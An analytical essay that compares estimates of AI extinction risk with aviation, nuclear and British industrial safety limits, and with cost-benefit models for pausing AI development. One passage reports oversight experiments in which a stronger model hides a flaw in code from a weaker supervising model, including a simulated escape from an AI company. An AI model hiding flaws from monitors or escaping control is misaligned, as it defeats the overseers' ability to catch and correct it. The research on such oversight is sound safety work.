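The limit is therefore based on what aviation had already achieved, a rough guess about causes and a round number of failure conditions. It applies to each condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a one in 10 million chance per flight-hour of a catastrophic system failure. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 of these aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Over the fleet's 90 million flight-hours, any one condition would have about a 9 percent chance of ever causing an accident, but the hundred together would cause about nine accidents. Most conditions have to be well below the limit for a fleet to be as safe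 as airlines and passengers expect.

Manufacturers cannot verify such a small probability by testing. Engineers would need about three billion flight-hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it happens less than once in a billion flight-hours. Instead, they calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts and the ways those failures could combine.

### Rules that apply whatever the probability

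The FAA does not rely on these calculations alone. Manufacturers have to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that seems, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. This is why an airliner has at least two engines and several hydraulic systems, separated enough that the failure of one is unlikely to disable the others. The FAA will also reject a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

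The FAA does not ask for a probability for some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lights. Too many things can lead to an emergency evacuation for anyone to calculate how likely a given kind is, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

Nuclear regulators likewise require several independent layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. Reactors need systems to prevent accidents, a containment building in case prevention fails, and emergency plans in case containment fails. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low.

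Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with calculated probabilities for the wider range of risks. A probability alone is therefore a poor description of how these industries control danger. An aircraft that met the one in a billion figure would still fail the FAA's rule if one broken sensor could make it crash.

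### Calculated risks and actual accidents

Airlines have more than met the standard that the Concorde figure was based on. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is roughly one in every 12 million hours from all causes, including weather and pilot error. This rate is about a tenth of the British estimate for the 1960s, although that estimate was for "severe" accidents, which are not quite the same as fatal ones.

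Aviation has a good record, but its risk calculations can still go wrong, as they did for the Boeing 737 MAX. A system that could push the aircraft's nose down relied on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within seconds, so it did not class the failure as catastrophic, and the ban on single points of failure did not apply. Two aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document their assumptions about pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA carried out that instruction in its 2024 guidance.

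The calculated risk of an accident at a nuclear plant can change a great deal even when nothing goes wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same owner and basic design. Engineers first calculated that the newer plant, Watts Bar, was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as the other, Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was only twice as likely. The group also says that a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric has been much less reliable in practice than in the risk assessments.

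In 1990 the NRC reviewed a sample of risk assessments for American reactors and found that the estimated risk of deaths was lower than its safety goals allowed. The worldwide accident record is harder to interpret. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a core damage rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would mean about two accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which damaged five cores in total, including three that melted at Fukushima.

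This is worse than the benchmark but does not prove that reactors fail to meet it. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, three or more accidents would still occur by chance about a third of the time. The American benchmark also never applied to the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl or the Japanese ones at Fukushima. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, more than the world has accumulated so far.

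Fukushima shows how a reassuring calculation can fail. Suppose a plant has two backup generators in its basement, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. A third generator in the same basement would hardly help, because the flood would disable it too.

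In March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup power supplies. Cooling failed at three reactors and their cores melted. The wave was about 14 metres high, more than twice the height the plant was designed to withstand. In 2008 the operator's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not yet acted on the result.

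The NRC responded in 2012 by ordering American plants to keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment that could cool the fuel after an extreme natural disaster. Operators had to comply even if their own calculations showed that losing all power was unlikely.

The accident also raised doubts about what the American goals measure. Radiation killed nobody outright, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The NRC's goals count only deaths, so an accident like this could empty a region for years and have little effect on whether a plant met the goals. Most of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore changing its rules to give more weight to economic damage. In 2013 the commissioners chose only to update their guidance on weighing costs and benefits, and said economic harm should not have the same regulatory status as the protection of health and safety.

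## Does a one percent chance of AI catastrophe exceed those limits?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thinks the risk from AI far exceeds any limit a nuclear regulator would accept. He said that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow" (Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*).

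That factor fits a 10 percent chance of extinction spread over a century, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. This is 100,000 times the looser of his two limits and a million times the stricter one. A 1 percent chance by 2100 is about 1.4 in 10,000 a year, which is still 14,000 times the looser limit and 140,000 times the stricter one.

Russell's meltdown figure is much stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The columnist Tanit Koch, describing the same argument, gives Russell's figure as one in a million. Designers of some newer reactors calculate rates below one in a million, but no American rule requires rates that low. If Russell had started from the NRC's benchmark and again required extinction to be 10 to 100 times rarer, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. A 1 percent estimate would still exceed that limit by a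 factor of 14 to 140.

According to NDTV, Russell wants governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence" and developers to prove that they meet those levels before they release a system. He compares advanced AI to an aeroplane that the whole world boards and never lands, so it has to work forever without a test flight. He doesn't expect companies to hold back by themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that he believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to "disarm", but that investors would replace anyone who did so alone.

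*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which the physicist Max Tegmark co-wrote, makes a similar comparison. It cites American figures for reactors and aircraft as examples of the numerical standards that AI lacks. The paper calls the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant". People could lose control and survive, so this number may be higher than the probability of extinction.

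The comparison reached a much wider audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios also noted that AI researchers who say 10 percent may mean only that they are very uncertain. A regulator's limit for aircraft has a more definite meaning, which is one reason to be careful with the comparison.

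### Did the Manhattan Project set a limit?

Tegmark's constant is named after Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set the air on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if these reactions released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the fire would spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became the head of the bomb laboratory, took the question to Compton.

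In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a newspaper supplement that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. A 1 percent chance of extinction is more than 3,000 times Compton's reported limit, so the story has become a popular precedent in arguments about AI.

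The precedent is doubtful. When another scientist repeated the figure in 1975, Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In a 1991 interview, later published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations that settled the question. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

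AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* says the limit is probably real, because Compton never disputed the article in the three years he lived after it appeared. That is weak evidence, since many people don't correct errors in Sunday supplements. The number has also changed as people retold the story. Horgan gives one in three million, while Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000.

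Bethe had spoken more cautiously in the 1940s. According to Time, he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". In a 1946 technical report, three of the project's scientists found that hot air would always lose energy faster than the reactions released it, but still recommended further work. The physicists had good reason to think the danger negligible when they tested the bomb in July 1945, but there is no reliable evidence that they agreed on an acceptable probability.

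Even if Compton did set the limit, he set it in secret, during a war in which he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. With 2.3 billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The physicists' answer to Teller is a more useful precedent. They understood the forces between nuclei well enough to calculate that the fire could not spread, and nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for superintelligent AI.

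In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists had a better documented argument about what risk of extinction is acceptable. Some people feared that the collider would create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. A committee used the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic ray collisions to calculate upper bounds on the risk, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on the assumptions. The committee called these bounds a comfortable margin in its first draft, but in the final version it declined to say what risk was acceptable. A second group, using evidence from exploding stars, described its bound of 2 in 100 million as "safe and stringent".

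The physicist Adrian Kent objected that a risk of 2 in 100 million, multiplied by the world's population, came to about 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have allowed the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. According to AI Impacts, Kent used existing radiation limits to derive a limit on extinction risk of 1 in a thousand trillion a year, or ten million times stricter if future generations count. He also wanted people with no stake in an experiment to agree on the limit well before anyone proposed to run it.

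### One percent as an individual risk

A 1 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over 74 years, is 1.36 in 10,000 a year. Because extinction kills everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is the same. HSE's upper limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000, so this risk is about 1.4 times the limit.

The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38 percent comes to 0.5 in 10,000 a year, or half the limit. That is still about 50 times the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable, so under the British system the ALARP duty to keep reducing the risk would apply.

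These results are close enough to the limit that the answer depends on when the risk occurs. If the entire 1 percent fell within one decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be ten times the limit for the public and equal to the limit for workers.

A limit on individual risk can also permit a surprisingly high chance of mass death. In the 2026 survey, the median expert who assumed slow progress gave a 2 percent chance by 2100 that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, which is 2.7 in 10,000 a year. If the event killed exactly a tenth, or 800 million people, an average person's yearly risk would be 0.27 in 10,000. That is within the British limit, at about a quarter of it.

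### One percent as an hourly risk

The aviation figure of one in a billion applies to each flight-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so an AI risk of 1.36 in 10,000 a year is about 15.5 in a billion per hour, roughly 15 times the aviation figure. But the aviation figure covers only one failure condition. An aircraft with a hundred such conditions, each at the limit, would have more than six times the hourly risk of AI.

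Using a different aviation figure can reverse the result. Engels and colleagues write that aircraft must have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour, which is close to the FAA's goal for fatal accidents in general aviation, mostly small private aircraft. Spread over every hour until 2100, a 1 percent chance of extinction gives an hourly rate about 650 times lower than that limit. Over the same period, the limit itself would allow a 99.8 percent chance of extinction.

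An hourly risk limit that works well for aircraft is of very little use to a regulator assessing extinction risk. A passenger is exposed for only a few hours per flight, and a crash kills at most several hundred people. The risk of extinction applies to everyone for all 8,760 hours of the year.

### One percent as a societal risk

Societal risk takes the number of deaths into account. The calculation extends the British limit for industrial sites in proportion to the death toll.

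1. HSE considers a site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.
2. On the line that engineers usually draw through this point, the number of deaths multiplied by the yearly chance always gives the same answer. Here it is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01.
3. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. The limit is therefore 0.01 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 800 billion a year.
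4. A 1 percent chance by 2100 is 1.36 in 10,000 a year. Dividing this by 1 in 800 billion gives about 109 million.

By this measure, a 1 percent chance of AI catastrophe exceeds the limit by a factor of about 100 million, and the superforecasters' estimate exceeds it by a factor of about 41 million. Under the older, steeper Dutch line, the factor for 1 percent would be nearly nine billion billion.

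### Which measure suits extinction?

The individual and societal answers differ so much because an individual limit does not depend on how many people share the risk. A factory that exposes 20 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 will kill one of them every 500 years on average. If a technology exposes all 8 billion people to the same risk, the average is 800,000 deaths a year. HSE similarly notes that identical chemical plants have the same hazard range wherever they are, but the consequences are more severe where more people live nearby.

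Societal risk is the better measure for a harm that kills everyone at once, but the British line accounts only for the number of deaths. After an explosion kills 50 people, a town can rebuild and a regulator can change the rules, but nobody could do either after extinction. There would also be no later generations, which is the only reason Kent's two limits differ by a factor of ten million.

Individual risk still measures the danger each person has to bear. HSE chose not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks at British chemical sites. If AI were such a site, an inspector would have firmer grounds to act on the individual risk, which is 1.4 times its limit, than on the societal risk, which is a hundred million times its limit.

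The table gives the highest estimate of extinction by 2100 that would meet each limit, assuming a constant yearly risk.

| Limit | Yearly chance allowed | Highest estimate by 2100 | How far 1 percent exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.74% | 1.4 times |
| American core damage benchmark, with AI as one reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 0.74% | 1.4 times |
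| Aviation figure for one failure condition, at all hours | 9 in a million | 0.065% | 15 times |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 0.0074% | 140 times |
| American goal for prompt deaths near a reactor | 5 in 10 million | 0.0037% | 270 times |
| Russell's looser limit for extinction | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 14,000 times |
| British societal limit, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 11 billion | 109 million times |
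| Kent's limit, without future generations | 1 in a thousand trillion | 1 in 14 trillion | 140 billion times |

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent meets only the first two limits. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone with a p(doom) of about 0.015 percent a techno-optimist. That figure meets the first three limits but is twice the level that Britain considers broadly acceptable.

### One reactor or a whole technology?

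Critics of the comparison can reply that safety limits apply to one reactor or aircraft, while a forecast about AI covers an entire technology. The world has roughly 440 power reactors. If each just met the American benchmark, there would be a core damage accident somewhere about every 23 years. That accident rate is more than 300 times the yearly rate for a 1 percent chance of extinction. No regulator has set a limit for nuclear power as a whole.

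This is a good objection to the core damage row in the table, but a much weaker one to the societal limit. Even if regulators gave AI the combined allowance of 10,000 British industrial sites, a 1 percent estimate would still be about 11,000 times higher than that allowance.

The reply also overlooks the difference between repeated, limited accidents and a single accident that kills everyone. When a reactor core melts, nearly everyone survives and the other reactors keep running, so doubling the number of reactors would mean more accidents of about the same size. If one AI system killed everyone, the safety of the others would not matter. If regulators divided the total risk allowed for AI among individual systems, as the Concorde officials did among failure conditions, the limit for each system would be stricter.

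Engels and colleagues offer a formula for repeated risks. If each attempt to control a new system fails with probability p, the chance of still being in control after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent, that chance falls to one half after 69 attempts, which would take 69 years at one attempt a year or about 17 years at four. The formula assumes that p stays constant. This might overstate the risk if engineers learn from each success, or understate it if every new system is harder to control.

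### Measured failures and expert judgment

Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor or aircraft partly from measured failures, whereas a forecaster who gives AI a 1 percent chance of causing extinction is relying on judgment. Touzet and colleagues note that AI lacks historical failure data and that developers have no complete blueprint of how their systems work, because training produces the internal structure. There is also no agreed standard to compare an estimate with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list setting risk criteria as an unsolved problem in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and note that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models.

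The contrast with other industries is real, though people can exaggerate it. In its report on nuclear power, HSE acknowledged that many experts thought numerical estimates of such risks were too uncertain, but it published limits anyway. Engineers also act on calculated risks before anything fails. In 1978 the designer of the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper, calculated that a storm of a strength that might come about once in 16 years could topple the building if a power cut disabled a device that steadied it. Workers soon reinforced the steel frame. However, that calculation was based on wind records and the laws of mechanics, so it is more like an asteroid forecast than an AI forecast.

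Researchers are looking for measurements that could replace some of the judgment. Engels and colleagues tested how well weaker language models can supervise stronger ones in four games. In one, the stronger model hid a flaw in a computer program and the weaker one looked for it. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger model were 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale, a gap at which the better player wins about ten games in eleven. The estimates ranged from 9 percent in a simulated escape from an AI company to 52 percent in a debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Failing at one of these games is far from a catastrophe, but the researchers hope that more realistic tests will eventually produce an estimate of the risk of losing control.

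Errors in the forecasts matter more for the individual limit than for the societal one. An estimate of 1 percent is so close to the British individual limit that a modest error would change the result, so it does not establish that AI has exceeded that limit. The societal limit would be exceeded even if the estimate were far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who says 1 percent when the true chance is one in a million, an exaggeration that could not be detected. If the chance of extinction by 2100 were one in a million, it would still be about 11,000 times what the extended British line allows.

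Someone could avoid that conclusion only by being almost certain that the danger does not exist. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the 1 percent estimate is right, and otherwise no risk. Their overall estimate is then 1 in 100,000, which is about 100,000 times the societal limit. Bethe could have met the limit because he thought ignition was impossible, but few people who give low estimates for AI say that catastrophe is impossible.

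The same reasoning shows that the limit is impractical. To demonstrate a risk below 1 in 11 billion, an analyst would need an argument with less than a 1 in 11 billion chance of containing a fatal mistake, and no risk analysis is that reliable. The collider would also have failed to meet the limit, because the bound of 2 in 100 million was far too high, even though the true risk may have been zero. A regulator who applied the extended line literally would have to forbid any activity for which somebody could describe a plausible route to extinction. Russell's looser limit is therefore easier to defend as a rule, although proving compliance with it would also be very hard.

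### Can a curve for factories reach extinction?

HSE did not want people to apply its societal limit directly even to dams, and extending it from 50 deaths to 8 billion multiplies the death toll by 160 million. No regulator has tested the limit anywhere near that scale. The people HSE consulted about its general approach to tolerable risk accepted the framework as universally applicable, but they were thinking of workplaces and industrial hazards.

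This objection is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 1 in 800 billion, but 1 percent would be acceptable only if the line were almost flat. If an accident ten times as deadly had to be only twice as rare, which is far more lenient than the usual line, the yearly limit for extinction would be about 1 in 1.5 million, and a 1 percent estimate would still be 200 times too high. For 1 percent to pass, the limit would have to require an accident ten times as deadly to be only about 5 percent rarer, which means society would have to treat the death of everyone as hardly worse than the death of 50 people.

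Some regulators multiply deaths by probability without drawing a curve. American rules for commercial rocket launches limit the expected number of casualties among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch, whether the risk is of a few casualties or many. Under that limit, a launch's chance of killing all 8 billion people could be no higher than 1 in 80 trillion.

The NRC's goal of adding no more than 0.1 percent to existing risks gives another limit. In Koch's account, Russell puts the chance of extinction from an asteroid at about 1 in 100 million a year. A thousandth of that is 1 in 100 billion, which is only eight times looser than the extended British line. Other natural dangers, such as giant volcanic eruptions, would raise the background risk and therefore the allowance. But a 1 percent estimate for AI exceeds this limit by a factor of about 14 million, so the background risk would have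 to be much larger to bring the estimate within it.

### Does society already accept risks this large?

Nuclear war is the obvious example. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice the figure for AI. For 800 million deaths, the extended British line would allow a risk of only 1 in 80 billion a year. The forecast works out to about 5.5 in 10,000 a year, roughly 44 million times that limit. Countries have lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years, and a defender of AI development can ask why AI should have to meet a standard that the world's most powerful governments don't apply to their own nuclear weapons.

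The two risks differ in how likely they are to cause extinction, since a nuclear war could kill billions and still leave people to rebuild. The same superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074 percent, about a fifth of their estimate for AI.

Governments have put up with the risk of nuclear war without approving it. No safety regulator ever examined that risk and found it tolerable, and governments have signed treaties, built hotlines and reduced their arsenals to lower it. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British Defence Secretary describes the "immense responsibility" of nuclear powers to avoid such a conflict at all costs. In HSE's terms, governments are closer to tolerating this risk than to accepting it. An existing danger is also a poor reason to add another. If nuclear war and AI each had an independent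 1 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, the combined chance would be almost 2 percent.

Governments will run risks far above any industrial limit when they believe they have a strong enough reason. Nuclear-armed states, for example, keep their weapons because they think deterrence prevents wars and protects them from attack. Anyone who uses those weapons as a precedent for AI therefore has to name a benefit of comparable importance.

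## Can the benefits of AI justify a risk of a few percent?

A fixed limit on risk, such as HSE's upper limit for the public, applies however useful the activity is. The ALARP duty doesn't require anyone to work out what society would lose without the activity either. This is reasonable for a chemical plant, since a safer plant can usually make the same product. It is harder to defend for a technology that might cure cancer, because people would die for lack of it.

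Cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of the future with and without advanced AI. Let W₀ be the value of the future without it, and W₁ the value if AI arrives and all goes well. If AI kills everyone with probability δ, and extinction has a value of zero, building AI is worthwhile when (1 − δ)W₁ is greater than W₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁. If AI would make the future 10 percent better, society should accept a risk of up to about 9 percent.

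Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, reasons similarly in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He thinks shutting AI down makes sense only if people care little about its benefits, and he is sure they care a great deal. Weighing these benefits against the risk still requires an estimate of how much better AI would make the future.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, modelled a society that can use AI to grow much faster at some risk of extinction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, measures how good a year of life is with a standard utility function:

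u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, which is 1 for the average American today. The constant ū sets the value of being alive, compared with zero for being dead. The parameter γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes u(c) = ū + ln c. Jones chooses ū to match the value Americans put on a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. A year of life at today's average consumption then has a utility of 6.

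If γ is 2, the formula is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Doubling consumption raises the score from 6 to 6.5, multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. People who already live comfortably would therefore be unwise to risk much for more. If γ is 1, the score has no ceiling, and it reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level.

In the first version of the model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Another year is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With γ at 1, that point comes after 40 years, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, it comes after 4.5 years and the total is 4 percent. With γ at 3, the total is 2 percent. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should never start using AI at any of these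 values of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

The second version replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but there is a chance that everyone dies at the start. The calculation below uses γ = 2.

1. Each future year counts for 2 percent less than the one before, 1 percent because of discounting (after allowing for births) and 1 percent because people die. A constant score of 7 is therefore worth 7/0.02, or 350.
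2. The 1/c that people fall short of the ceiling shrinks as they get richer. Without AI it comes to 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves a total of 325.
3. With AI it comes to only 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, which leaves 341.7.
4. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives unlimited consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
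|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent. A one-time risk of 1 percent would be acceptable in every case in the table. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament was 3 percent, which would be too high for growth alone to justify if γ is 3. Much higher risks are acceptable near γ = 1, but Jones finds that case unappealing because, at 1 or below, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Economists more often use values above 1.

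The cutoffs apply only to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones acknowledges that if waiting could make AI safer, it might be better to wait even when the risk is below the cutoff. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would want lower cutoffs.

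### Longer lives

Medical progress changes the result far more than wealth does. The last column of the table assumes that AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises to more than a quarter, even when extra consumption soon loses its value. Medical progress and extinction both affect how long people live, so people can trade one against the other directly, and a second century of life doesn't lose its value as extra consumption does.

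Most of this effect comes from medicine alone. In the same model with γ at 2, halving the death rate while growth stays at 2 percent gives a cutoff of about 26 percent. Even if AI cut the death rate by only a tenth while raising growth to 10 percent, the cutoff would be 9.7 percent, about twice the figure for growth alone.

But the higher cutoff applies only if the medical progress depends on the dangerous AI. If safer tools would halve the death rate anyway, the cutoff for adding dangerous AI falls back to 4.3 percent. Houlden (2024) makes a similar point about wealth in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. If growth would continue without AI, the case for a large gamble is weaker.

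Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for his warnings about superintelligence, takes the argument from longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy if the chance that everyone dies as a result is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

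### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom accepts that a choice between now and never is too simple, so he also calculates the best delay when safety research gradually lowers the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20 percent and more than nine years for a starting risk of 50 percent. If the risk starts at 1 percent, it is best to launch at once unless research can remove more than about nine-tenths of the risk in a year.

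The advice for a 1 percent risk follows from his assumption about death rates. If people have an average of 40 years left and the death rate is constant, one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies each year. Waiting a year would therefore lead to more deaths than accepting a 1 percent risk, and even a delay that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile only if it lasted at most about five months.

However, the real death rate is much lower. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the population. The 80 million expected deaths from a 1 percent chance of extinction equal about 15 months of ordinary deaths. Removing the risk would justify a delay of up to 15 months if superintelligence would immediately end all death. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay could last about 13 years.

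The loss from a delay may be even smaller than that. People could keep using existing models during a halt on new ones. Clinical trials also take years, so if laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, a year without better AI would postpone few cures. Supporters of the normal technology view have particular reason to accept this, because they expect the benefits of each new model to spread slowly.

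The timing of a pause matters too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause lasts between about four and sixteen months in seven of his eight scenarios. If the initial risk is 1 percent, no pause is worthwhile in any of them.

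Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or let computing power build up so that AI advances in one sudden jump when the pause ends. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The value of avoiding a 1 percent risk

The same arithmetic gives a budget for safety. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they design safety rules. This "value of a statistical life" reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

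Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American economic output, about $85,000 a person. Spread over ten years, this one-time sum for removing the whole risk would equal about 12 percent of output a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

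How much to spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk within a decade. He also assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. He calculates that the United States should then spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent, though in a third of them the best amount is zero.

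These percentages look far too high given the value Jones himself places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In his example, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 a person. He appears to have counted the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

The basic calculation doesn't depend on that model, and it still supports a large budget. Spending 1 percent of output for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person. That would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk.

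A low estimate justifies less spending if the risk is spread over the rest of the century. If the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 1 percent and the risk is constant over time, the chance in any one decade is only about 0.14 percent. The same spending would have to remove more than three-fifths of that decade's risk to pay for itself, unless the research also protected people later. Safety research probably would, since a method for controlling AI systems remains useful after the spending ends.

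### Halt, licence or resilience?

The $100,000 figure is the most that any policy against a 1 percent risk could be worth to one American. Policies remove different shares of the risk and have different costs, so the figure alone can't be used to choose between them. The numbers in this table are invented, and the costs include the benefits people lose.

| Policy | Risk removed | Value per person | Cost per person | Net benefit |
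|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0.1 points | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Licensing | 0.3 points | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Halt | 0.7 points | $70,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |

Licensing is best here. If licences removed only 0.15 points of risk, their net benefit would fall to $5,000 and a halt would be best. If a halt also removed only 0.15 points, because development mostly moved to other countries, resilience would be best. Supporters of any of these policies therefore have to estimate its effect as well as the size of the danger. A government can combine the policies, but it should count only the extra risk that each one removes.

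In recent models, the risk depends heavily on who pauses and how quickly AI advances. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of global catastrophe is 6.7 percent if rival developers all observe a two-year pause. It is 29 percent if only the leader pauses, which it can do for at most 12 months before a competitor overtakes it. If AI takes twice as long to advance from automating software work to surpassing top experts, the two figures rise to 26 and 49 percent.

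Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a developer that devotes all its computing power to safety research before resuming its old schedule. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of losing control of AI, which is far above any low estimate. The policy lowers that chance to 8 percent and reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13 percent. But this works only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive it is.

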